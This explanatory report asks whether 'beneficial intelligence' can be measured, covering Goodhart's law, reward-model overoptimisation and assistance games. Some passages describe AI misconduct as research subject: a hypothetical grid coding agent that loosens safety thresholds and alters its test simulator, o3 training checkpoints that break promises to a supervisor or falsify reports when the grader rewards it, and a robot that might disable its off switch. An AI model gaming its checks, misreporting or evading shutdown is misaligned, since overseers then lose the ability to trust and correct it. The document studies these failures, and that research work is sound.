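# Can "beneficial intelligence" be made a measurable goal for AI research?

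## The goal of "beneficial intelligence" and what measuring it would require

Beneficial intelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) developed to make people, or all beings that matter morally, better off. The phrase comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), 23 short statements about how people should develop and govern AI. Under the first, the goal of AI research should be "to create not undirected intelligence, but beneficial ...". Undirected intelligence is capability that researchers pursue for its own sake, leaving its uses for later. Few people object to the goal, but it is difficult to act on because a funder or laboratory must operationalise it, which means turning it into a definition, a measure and a rule for using that measure in decisions.

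### The principle and the argument over its wording

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit organisation, founded in 2014, that tries to steer powerful technologies towards benefit and away from large-scale risks. In January 2015, as Galef reported in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), leading researchers signed an open letter calling for work on making AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), has since drawn more than 11,000 signatures. Its signatories described earlier AI research as focused mostly on techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose", which amounts to undirected intelligence. The goal they set instead was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". This differs slightly from making AI beneficial, because people often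 want things that do them no good.

Two years later the institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, which produced the principles. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) describes how they were drafted. The staff distilled a list from existing reports, surveyed the attendees, had small groups rewrite the list at the meeting, and then polled everyone on each version. They kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported. A procedure like this favours wording that people can accept while meaning different things by it. It also measures agreement only among the participants, and *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) classes the Asilomar list among the "industry-driven" principles of the past decade.

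The different meanings surfaced within months, when the institute's Ariel Conn asked researchers and ethicists about the text. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, had signed the principles but thought "beneficial" lacked a definition. "It means different things to different people," Lin told Conn in *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), adding that "it's rare that you could benefit everybody". If maximising benefit usually means going against the interests of some group, then anyone who adopts the goal has also adopted consequentialism, perhaps without noticing. Consequentialism holds that outcomes alone make actions right or wrong, and rights and duties are hard to include in a sum of benefits.

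John Havens, who ran an initiative on AI ethics at the engineers' association IEEE, liked the word for much the same reason that Lin distrusted it. Havens argued to Conn in *John C. Havens Interview* (2017) that anyone who says "beneficial" has to say what they mean, whom it is beneficial for and what they are putting first. He suggested doing this by picking ten indicators from the Better Life Index of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, or from the United Nations' development goals, and setting out to raise them.

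Susan Craw, a computer scientist at Robert Gordon University in Aberdeen, found the sentence oddly worded. In the Future of Life Institute's *Susan Craw Interview*, Craw would have preferred "beneficial research" as the goal, "because that's a more well-defined thing". Craw has a point, since a funder can inspect a research project's budget, team and usually its intended use, whereas the same intelligence can serve a hospital or a fraudster. But Craw's examples of research that people believe will do good include making companies more efficient, which doesn't answer Lin's question, because efficiency may benefit the owners and not the staff they no longer need. Craw also held that AI technologies should benefit people when taken as a whole, without each one having to benefit many. That seems right as a view of society, but it is an awkward guide to funding, since the promoter of any weak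 project can point to the benefits of the others.

Some of this disagreement comes from confusing three things that the goal could direct: which research people do, how a model behaves, and what happens in society. The Asilomar principles cover these separately, starting with research in Principle 1. Under Principle 10, which is about behaviour, designers should make sure that highly autonomous systems act in line with human values. Under Principles 14, 15 and 23, which are about society, the benefits and prosperity from AI should be shared widely.

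An AI system that tutors children in mathematics can be judged by the research behind it, by its behavior, or by its effects, and evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. A foundation decides whether to pay for the research, and the developers decide whether the tutor explains a step or just gives the answer. Whether children end up knowing more mathematics depends on both decisions, on which families can afford the product, and on whether schools respond by employing fewer teachers. Evidence that the tutor is patient and polite, for example, does not show that children learned anything from it.

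### Why an aligned system need not be beneficial

The most readily available substitute for benefit in AI research is alignment, which means getting a system to act according to somebody's aims or values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six views on whose aims a system should follow and what kind of aims they should be. The table applies each view to the mathematics tutor when a pupil with homework due asks it for the answers.

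| The tutor aligns with the pupil's... | What it does |
|---|---|
| instructions | Gives the answers, exactly as she typed the request |
| expressed intentions | Gives the answers with working, because she plainly means to hand them in |
| revealed preferences | Gives the answers unasked next time, because she always picks that option |
| informed preferences | Does what she would want if she knew what the exam will demand |
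| interests | Teaches her the method, because knowing it is good for her |
| values, or those of her society | Teaches her the method, and will not help her cheat her classmates |

Cullen O'Keefe (2020), who worked at OpenAI at the time, used this list to distinguish alignment from benefit in a series of posts on "AI Benefits", published for comment in *Jural Networks* and on two discussion forums. *AI Benefits Post 2* argues that a system that follows a person's instructions, intentions or preferences serves that person's desires, which may or may not be beneficial. A system that follows a person's interests does serve that person's good, but beneficial AI has to serve many people, or every being that matters morally. Gabriel gives the example of theft, which may well be in the thief's interest. O'Keefe concluded that only a system aligned with values would be beneficial by definition.

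Even alignment with values does not guarantee benefit. O'Keefe quoted Gabriel's definition as far as "what it morally ought to do" but left out the rest, "as defined by the individual or society". The full definition offers no guarantee, because a society can define morality badly. Gabriel said explicitly that in practice AI can align only with beliefs about value, not with value itself. Even a system that acted morally might not bring the most benefit. Gabriel noted that it could be wrong to scapegoat an innocent person even if doing so would avert violence and serve the collective interest. A system that rightly refused would then leave people worse off in total. So none of the six kinds of alignment amounts to benefit.

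A system can also do good without being well aligned, as O'Keefe pointed out. A tutor that ignores a pupil's demand for answers disobeys her, but is probably better for her than one that complies.

Alignment can still be useful. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) treats the ability to follow instructions and understand preferences as a possible stepping stone to the social goal, but observes that researchers have tended to focus on the wishes of a single human operator. Systems can also harm people other than the operator. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of systems that pursue user engagement and help spread misinformation, which harms society as well as the user.

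### What counts as a good life

Any measure of benefit also presupposes a view of well-being, meaning what makes a life go well for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the standard division of theories. Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good for people regardless of their attitudes toward them. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, offers a typical list: health, knowledge, autonomy, achievement, friendship and aesthetic experience. A book chapter also titled *Well-Being* adds perfectionism, which holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person develops human capacities.

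The four theories disagree about a man who devotes his life to counting the blades of grass in a field, an example that Gabriel takes from the literature on rationality. The man neglects his health and his friends, and he wants only to count. On a simple desire theory, his life is going well. On hedonism, that depends on whether he enjoys the counting. An objective list theorist would say that he lacks most of the goods on the list, and a perfectionist would say that he is wasting his capacities. If an AI assistant helped him count faster, whether it benefited him would depend on which theory is true, and data about how he uses the assistant can't settle that.

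Philosophers are not about to settle it either. Reichlin finds objective lists intuitively more plausible than hedonism or desire theories, while the chapter on *Well-Being* claims that objective lists face fatal objections and defends an idealised form of the desire theory. Much can still be measured without agreement on a theory. Gabriel thinks the disagreement about well-being is relatively narrow, since most people accept core elements such as physical health, nutrition, shelter, education and social relationships. A hedonist wants a child cured of malaria because malaria is miserable, and a perfectionist because a sick child cannot develop, but both would accept the same count of cured children. The choice of theory matters much more for products that give people what they ask for but few other benefits.

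Benefit may include more than well-being. O'Keefe put maximising well-being first but also listed secondary goals: fair distribution, respect for people's autonomy, a democratic say in decisions, and modesty in predicting how a plan will affect something as complex as the world economy. He acknowledges in a footnote that trading these off against one another is a very hard and unsolved problem.

### From a concept to a decision

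Suppose a foundation can pay for one of several AI tutoring projects and wants the most beneficial. It has to take four steps.

1. It starts from a concept: the project should benefit pupils.
2. It chooses a definition. After a year with the tutor, pupils should understand school mathematics better than they would have without it.
3. It chooses an indicator. Let *T* be the average score on a standard test among pupils who used the tutor, and *C* the average among similar pupils who did not. The indicator is the difference, *T* − *C*.
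4. It adopts a decision rule. If *k* is the cost per pupil, it funds the project with the highest (*T* − *C*)/*k*, provided that *T* − *C* clears some minimum.

The definition leaves out everything that is not mathematics, including whether the children still like school. The indicator then replaces understanding with a test score. The score is a proxy, a measurable substitute for a goal that nobody can measure directly.

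Suppose tutor A raises scores by six points and tutor B by four, at the same cost, so the foundation funds A. But A may have raised scores by drilling pupils in the format of the questions. If A's pupils then do no better on unfamiliar problems than children who never used it, while B's pupils do better, the foundation chose the wrong tutor even though it compared the scores correctly.

The score in that case lacked construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. The term comes from psychological testing, where "intelligence" and "anxiety" pose the same problem as "benefit". Nobody can compare a score directly with the concept itself, so the evidence has to be indirect. If the test measures understanding, pupils who score well should also solve unfamiliar kinds of problems and cope better with next year's course. Their scores should not depend much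 on unrelated things, such as typing speed. Each successful check adds some confidence, but no single check is enough to establish validity.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the research agenda that accompanied the 2015 open letter, distinguishes verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). Verification means proving that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A verified system can still fail to be beneficial because φ is false in the real world, as when pupils pass the tutor's answers around, or because ψ is the wrong requirement. The paper illustrates the second problem with a robot vacuum cleaner whose designer should have asked for a clean floor but instead told it to clean up as much dirt as possible.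 The robot repeatedly dumps out its container and cleans up the same dirt.

It is currently impossible to prove that meeting ψ produces benefit because, as Russell and colleagues explained, "beneficial" has no formal definition of its own against which to check ψ. They also suggested that real GDP per head may fail to capture the gains and losses of a heavily automated economy. Mathematical proof can show that a system meets ψ, but whether ψ or any other measure captures benefit remains a matter of evidence and argument.

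### Five tests for a measure of benefit

The five tests below are original to this report, though some draw on the works above. They apply to anything someone proposes to measure in place of benefit.

1. *Whose benefit counts?* An average can rise because the strongest pupils race ahead while the weakest stand still. O'Keefe's example in *AI Benefits Post 4* is a new vaccine that AI helps to develop and that anyone may make. In principle the whole world gains. In practice people who would never have caught the disease gain little, and people whom the distributors cannot reach gain nothing.

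2. *Does the measure track benefit?* This is the question of construct validity, and it arises before anyone has tried to push the score up. The drilled pupils fail it.

3. *Would undirected research score as well?* If a general chatbot, built with no thought of schools, raises test scores as much as the tutor does, then the scores give the foundation no reason to prefer tutoring research. O'Keefe drew a similar line in *Introducing "AI Benefits"*, setting aside the benefits that profit-seeking firms would deliver anyway. A commenter replied that markets might produce the vast majority of AI's benefits, and that may be so. A measure that fails this test may be measuring something good. It just cannot tell a funder which way to steer, which matters a good deal for the proposal that the field replace artificial general intelligence with human benefit as its goal.

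4. *Does the measure survive optimisation?* Optimisation pressure is how hard a person, an institution or a training process pushes to raise a score. A test that tracked understanding well while nobody cared about the result may stop tracking it once money depends on it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

5. *Would it ever change which project somebody funds or drops?* In *AI Benefits Post 5*, O'Keefe held that organisations handing out benefits should probably revise their plans in the light of evaluations. The way to find out whether they will is to ask beforehand what result would make them withdraw the money. If the foundation has no answer, its measure is decoration. Havens's ten national indicators do well on whose benefit counts and probably fail here, because health and income across a country move for hundreds of reasons, and a laboratory choosing between two projects could not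 say which of them had moved the figures.

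## Why a proxy for benefit can fail once it is optimised

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, trace it to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audits of British universities. Neither version explains why the measure fails or how much damage follows. A funder needs to know both, because some failures are only mildly disappointing and others leave it worse off than if it had chosen at random.

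### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail once it is optimised. A public fund that supports medical AI to improve patients' health could encounter all four.

- *Regressional.* The fund ranks proposals by a panel's estimate of their benefit. Some estimates are too high, and those proposals are more likely to reach the top of the list. The winners will probably do more good than the losers, but less than the panel predicted.
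- *Extremal.* In small pilots, the tools that doctors consult most often are also the ones that help patients most. The fund therefore backs a tool that doctors consult for every patient at every visit, and they no longer have time to examine anyone. Selection has pushed the measure into a range where the old relationship does not hold.
- *Causal.* Projects with a hospital partner tend to do more good, because capable teams both attract partners and build useful tools. The fund assigns a partner to every team. Now every project has the marker of quality, and no team has become more capable.
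- *Adversarial.* A laboratory that would rather build general-purpose models learns that the fund counts medical projects. It relabels its existing work as medical, and the count goes up.

Regressional failure is unavoidable, since any inexact score contains some error, but it is the easiest to manage. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests a Bayesian correction, in which a decision-maker estimates the gap between the score and the true value and subtracts it. A fund that knows how unreliable its panel is can mark down the highest scores accordingly. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate, because the relationship between score and benefit changes abruptly and outside the range anyone has observed.

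### Why the tails decide the outcome

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work with a very simple model:

*M* = *G* + *ξ*

Here *G* is the true goal, *M* is the proxy, and *ξ* is the discrepancy between them. Optimising means discarding every option whose proxy score falls below a threshold *m*, then raising *m*. The model applies both to a committee choosing among proposals and to a training process selecting among versions of an AI system. As the threshold rises, the proxy may or may not stay correlated with the goal among the remaining options, and those options may do better or worse on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four outcomes.

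| Outcome | Correlation between proxy and goal among the survivors | Expected goal among the survivors |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Fades to zero | Still rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

Suppose the benefit of medical AI projects follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 4, and the panel's error follows an independent one with mean 0 and variance 1. For high thresholds, the expected goal is then about

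Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*ξ*)) × *m* = 4/5 × *m* = 0.8*m*

For projects that just clear a threshold of 10, about 8 points come from real benefit and 2 from the panel's error. If the fund raises the threshold to 20, the expected benefit rises to about 16, so optimising still helps. But the correlation between score and benefit falls from 0.89 across all projects to about 0.2 among those that score above 20. This outcome is benign because the finalists are excellent as a group, but the score is a poor guide to which of them is best, so the fund could reasonably draw lots among them.

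In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, the goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so most projects do a little good and very successful ones are rare. The discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are uncommon but much less so than under a bell curve. Its parameters are *η*, the smallest possible discrepancy, and *b*, which is larger when the tail is thinner. For a high threshold *m*, the expected goal is about (*η*/*m*)^(*b* − 1). With *b* = 3, *η* = 1 and *m* = 30, this is (1/30)², so a fund that picked only projects scoring above 30 would get an average benefit of about 0.001, compared with 1 if it picked projects at random.

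In this example, the odds of a true benefit above 30 are about one in ten trillion, while an error above 30 occurs in about one in 900 projects. Almost every project that scores above the threshold therefore does so because of an enormous error, and raising the threshold only selects for larger errors. With the two bell curves, an extreme error is about as rare as an extreme benefit, so a high score most likely comes from a large benefit plus some favourable error.

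Heavy tails explain why the discrepancy dominates the score, but the expected benefit drops below average because, in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the projects with the least benefit tend to have the largest discrepancies. Something similar may hold where teams with nothing else to offer put their effort into raising their score. If the discrepancy were independent of the benefit, choosing by score would amount to choosing at random, and the expected benefit would return to the average of 1. The dependence also means that a heavier tail isn't always worse, since with a thinner tail (*b* = 4) the expected benefit at the same threshold falls to 1/27,000.

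Dependence between the goal and the discrepancy can do harm even without heavy tails. Suppose both are normally distributed, the goal with variance 1 and the discrepancy with variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5. The expected goal is then −0.25 times the score, so a higher score tends to come at the expense of the goal. A fund could at least notice this before optimising the proxy, because the proxy would already correlate negatively with benefit.

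Heavy tails are much harder to notice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed discrepancies. If the correlation between proxy and goal is *ρ*, selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/*ρ*² − 1) can be counterproductive. By this rule, a funder should accept at least about half of all applicants when the correlation is 0.9, and at least 14% when it is 0.99. Picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.99, then by their approximation a funder could pick the best of about 50 billion candidates before the proxy stops being informative.

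Studies that test construct validity usually report a correlation, but a proxy with a given correlation may withstand nearly unlimited optimisation or hardly any. It is also difficult to think of a proxy that correlates with human benefit at 0.99. To find out how much optimisation a proxy can withstand, researchers have to check what the highest-scoring options did for people.

### What a proxy leaves out

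A proxy often differs from actual benefit because it omits something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), which first appeared in 2020 and anticipates much of the later theory. In their model, people value *L* attributes of the world, and a designer gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, more of one attribute means less of another.

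If the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute left out of its score ends at its lowest possible value. This is because, as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can raise its score by moving resources from that attribute to one that counts.

That need not be a disaster, since some attributes have a tolerable minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people's total utility eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which is typical where returns diminish. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. For example, a hospital that optimises for the number of patients treated can probably function with neglected gardens, but not with neglected infection control.

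Their example is a system that recommends content. People value four things about it: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. As the system optimises this objective, total utility rises, levels off and then falls. The same thing happens whichever two attributes the designers choose. A funder who evaluated the system only once, early on, would find real gains and approve it.

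Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two solutions. The robot could leave every attribute omitted from the objective unchanged, so that any increase in the score is a real improvement, but it would then have to protect things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, people could keep revising the objective so that it always includes whatever matters most to them at that moment. Small steps then guarantee improvement, provided that the robot wastes no resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. If the robot might waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best available guarantee.

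A proxy can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at an intermediate goal or go on to a final one. The final goal brings a much larger reward, but a long unproductive period follows it. If the proxy gives even slight credit for the intermediate goal, the agent gets a higher average reward by staying there permanently. Similarly, a medical AI fund might give teams a little credit every year for maintaining a promising dataset and a large, one-time credit for a treatment that works. This could lead teams to keep maintaining datasets instead of developing treatments.

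### How much a safe objective would have to contain

If a proxy fails because of what it omits, a designer might try to include everything. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information that would take. It considers objectives that are fixed in advance and score only outcomes, regardless of how the system brings them about. The argument does not cover objectives that score the actions themselves, such as those used to train a system to imitate people.

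One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The utility company scores it on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The score improves, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An incompetent agent could not have done this, since the engineers would have rejected its code.

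To define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A system that acts at random achieves little, but it also breaks little. A supremely capable system with a randomly chosen goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, and the result would probably be worth almost nothing to people. Performance is catastrophic when its expected value falls below a threshold *V* somewhere between those two levels. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this much information about what people want:

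*I* ≥ *D*(*V*, *q*) / *p*

The baseline *q* is roughly the value that a capable system achieves by pursuing a random goal (strictly, the mean plus half a standard deviation). *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities, and it grows as good outcomes become harder to reach by chance. The attainability *p* is the highest chance a capable system has of bringing about any single outcome it tries for. Dividing by *p* reflects the need for contingency plans. The designer doesn't know which good outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to rank a great many of them correctly.

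The formula sounds more alarming than its results for moderate numbers. Take a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million:

*D* = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.3 bits

*I* ≥ 2.3 × 1,000,000 = 2.3 million bits

The 2.3 million bits amount to about 290 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph. A person's choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so a company with no other source of information would need at least 2.3 million choices. Collecting them would be expensive but possible, and language models also learn a good deal from their training text about what people want.

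Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. A complete record of everything the grid's software will do might take terabytes to specify, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of such records. But *D* grows only with the logarithm of rarity, so lowering the baseline from one in a hundred to one in a billion raises *D* from 2.3 bits to about 14. For *D* to reach one terabyte, the baseline would have to be around one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

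Good outcomes may be that rare among all conceivable ones, since nearly every long string of sensor readings is noise. But a short rule can exclude noise, and the theorem doesn't allow for such rules because it assumes that each outcome's value is independent of every other's. Under that assumption, a designer who specifies that a blackout in Leeds would be bad gives the system no information about whether a blackout in Bradford would be bad too.

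Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into independent groups and all outcomes in a group have the same value. They argue that the contingency plan may still have to cover millions or billions of groups, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable. That seems fair, but *D* now depends on how rare the safe groups are, and with a sensible grouping they need not be very rare. The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of what is attainable, which is doubtful because people's wishes were formed in this world. The theorem shows what would make a fixed objective dangerous, but it does not estimate the danger for any actual system.

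The same paper has a more encouraging result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. For any limit on how much information a proxy can carry, however tight, some proxy within that limit improves on the starting point if the system optimises it gently enough. The main condition is that some choices that look equally good to an ignorant agent are actually better than others. A crude measure of benefit can therefore be worth using. The theorem guarantees that a suitable amount of optimisation pressure exists, but it gives no way to find it.

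Gentle optimisation also limits the good that a capable system can do, so Marklund and colleagues propose that the system should keep learning people's preferences while it works. Designers could watch the system and correct it, and the system could ask about outcomes it is unsure about and gather further evidence from its surroundings. Assistance games, in which a machine starts out uncertain about what people want, develop the same idea. Continued learning is consistent with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about revising the objective, but Marklund and colleagues leave the conditions under which it averts catastrophe to future work. It also depends on the quality of the feedback, because people who reward flattery will get more of it however often the system updates.

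### Finding the point where optimisation turns harmful

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that the optimisation of general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit. But if they are right about the breaking point, nobody can know in advance whether a proposed limit comes before it.

Researchers can find the point at which a proxy starts to fail by running an experiment in which they define the true score themselves. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which predict human judgements and supply the score for training another model. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward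 models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy using two methods. In best-of-*n*, the language model generated *n* answers and the researchers kept the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-*n*, it followed the curve

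*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the model's original answers and the optimised ones, and *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this form using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data led to better gold scores. Developers often add a penalty for straying from the original model, but in this experiment it worked only like stopping early. It did not raise the gold score that the model reached at a given distance.

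These were models of the GPT-3 generation, and the gold standard was itself a reward model, so the constants are of historical interest. The shape of the curve still matters because it rules out the mildest explanation, that ordinary regressional error alone was responsible. Gao and colleagues derive the same ratio of variances that gave 0.8 in the medical fund example. Where that ratio applies, the true score can only rise with the proxy, but the gold score fell.

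In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if a reward model's error has a light tail, relaxing the penalty can raise true utility without limit. If the tail is heavy, some versions of the trained model earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. The reward models they measured appeared light-tailed, which counts against the view of Maier and colleagues that strong Goodhart effects are plausibly the default. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Majka and El-Mhamdi class the proof among those that assume the error is independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues also warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

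A medical AI fund has no gold model, but it can pay for a few expensive measurements that nobody optimises, such as following a random sample of patients for several years. If those results get worse while the routine score keeps rising, the fund can optimise less for the routine score.

### When a model aims at the grader

The language models in Gao and colleagues' experiment drifted towards answers that the proxy scored too highly. A more capable model may instead infer what its grader rewards and aim for that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves the same as one that shares their aims, so developers cannot tell the two apart by observation alone.

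Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, they measured it by changing those beliefs.

They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one way of writing a list in code and the company's leadership prefers another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

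grader gap = (rate of a style when the grader prefers it and leadership does not) − (rate of the same style when leadership prefers it and the grader does not)

A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over that of the other authority. The documents need to set the two in conflict because, if they mentioned only the grader's preference, a model might infer that users want the same thing and adopt the style to help them. The researchers also had reason not to state the preference in the prompt, where a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

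The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports checks of the method on models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests for reward. In the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on one coding style was 86 percentage points, against 33 in the unmodified model. In a weaker reward-cheating model based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points against 2. The team also trained three models, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most cases, but on three of four evaluations the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that model's training rather than the method, which is plausible because the original model had favoured the grader even more.

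They then tested four checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training. Gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less.

The most striking result concerns honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could not finish the job without it. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finished tasks and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted finished tasks.

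| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw the documents. It changed its behaviour because it believed that the grader rewards honesty. Anyone who saw only the 9% rate would have thought the model was fairly honest. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model can falsify reports to regulators.

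The figures do not describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released. The trend was clear on short programming problems and on the promise task, but weaker and mixed on two other evaluations, and Højmark and colleagues say they do not know why. They considered other explanations for the overall rise, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and found none that accounted for it.

If developers rewarded a model for a measure of benefit, training could produce the same dependence on the grader. The model would do well on the measure whenever it expected to be scored, including during validity checks. Training against the bad behaviour may not help, because it could just change what the model believes the grader rewards. To find out whether a model would keep benefiting people without the score, a developer would have to change what the model believes about the score, as Højmark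 and colleagues did, and check whether the benefit continues.

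## Human preferences as the definition of benefit: Russell's assistance games

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants machines that treat any score only as evidence about the goal, whereas a reward-seeking model treats its score as the goal itself. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) calls such machines "provably beneficial" and gives three principles for building them: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. On this view, a machine is beneficial to the extent that people get what they prefer, which amounts to a desire theory of well-being with a method for finding out what people desire.

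### How an assistance game works

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) had already given the idea a mathematical form. It defined what researchers now call an assistance game, which has two players, a human H and a robot R.

- *Preferences.* A parameter *θ* describes what the human wants. The human knows *θ* and the robot does not.
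- *Prior.* Before play begins, both players know how probable each possible *θ* is.
- *Reward.* At each step both players act, and both receive the same reward *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*), where *s* is the state of the world and *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are their actions.

The players try to maximise the expected sum of these rewards, with later rewards discounted. The robot's reward depends on what the human actually wants, so it gets no reward for fooling the human.

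Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals by watching them act as if no robot were there. In an assistance game, the person can do better by teaching the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person who makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot that then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth *θ* and a staple 1 − *θ*. Suppose *θ* is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that saw this and started with no idea of *θ* would conclude that it lies between 0.5 and 1, and would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each as a hint, a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.04 on their own items to gain 3.2 on the robot's.

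### Why an uncertain machine would accept being switched off

The best-known result about assistance games concerns shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a small game in which a robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide. Suppose an assistant could cancel a family's holiday and book a cheaper one, and it estimates that this would be worth +10 to the family with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

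| The assistant's choice | If the plan is good (0.6) | If the plan is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, and accepts the answer | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Asking is best because the family knows whether the plan is good and will stop it only if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a rational human, and does strictly better if it is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. This holds even for a very confident robot. If the plan has a 99% chance of being worth +10 and a 1% chance of being worth −20, acting has an expected value of 9.7 and asking has one of 9.9.

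Here "provably" refers to an incentive within a model. The proof assumes that the human has a utility function and chooses according to it, that the human understands the plan, that asking costs nothing, and that the robot's probabilities are right. It also assumes that the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from whether the human presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

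Human error matters most when the robot is confident. Suppose the family gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Asking is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

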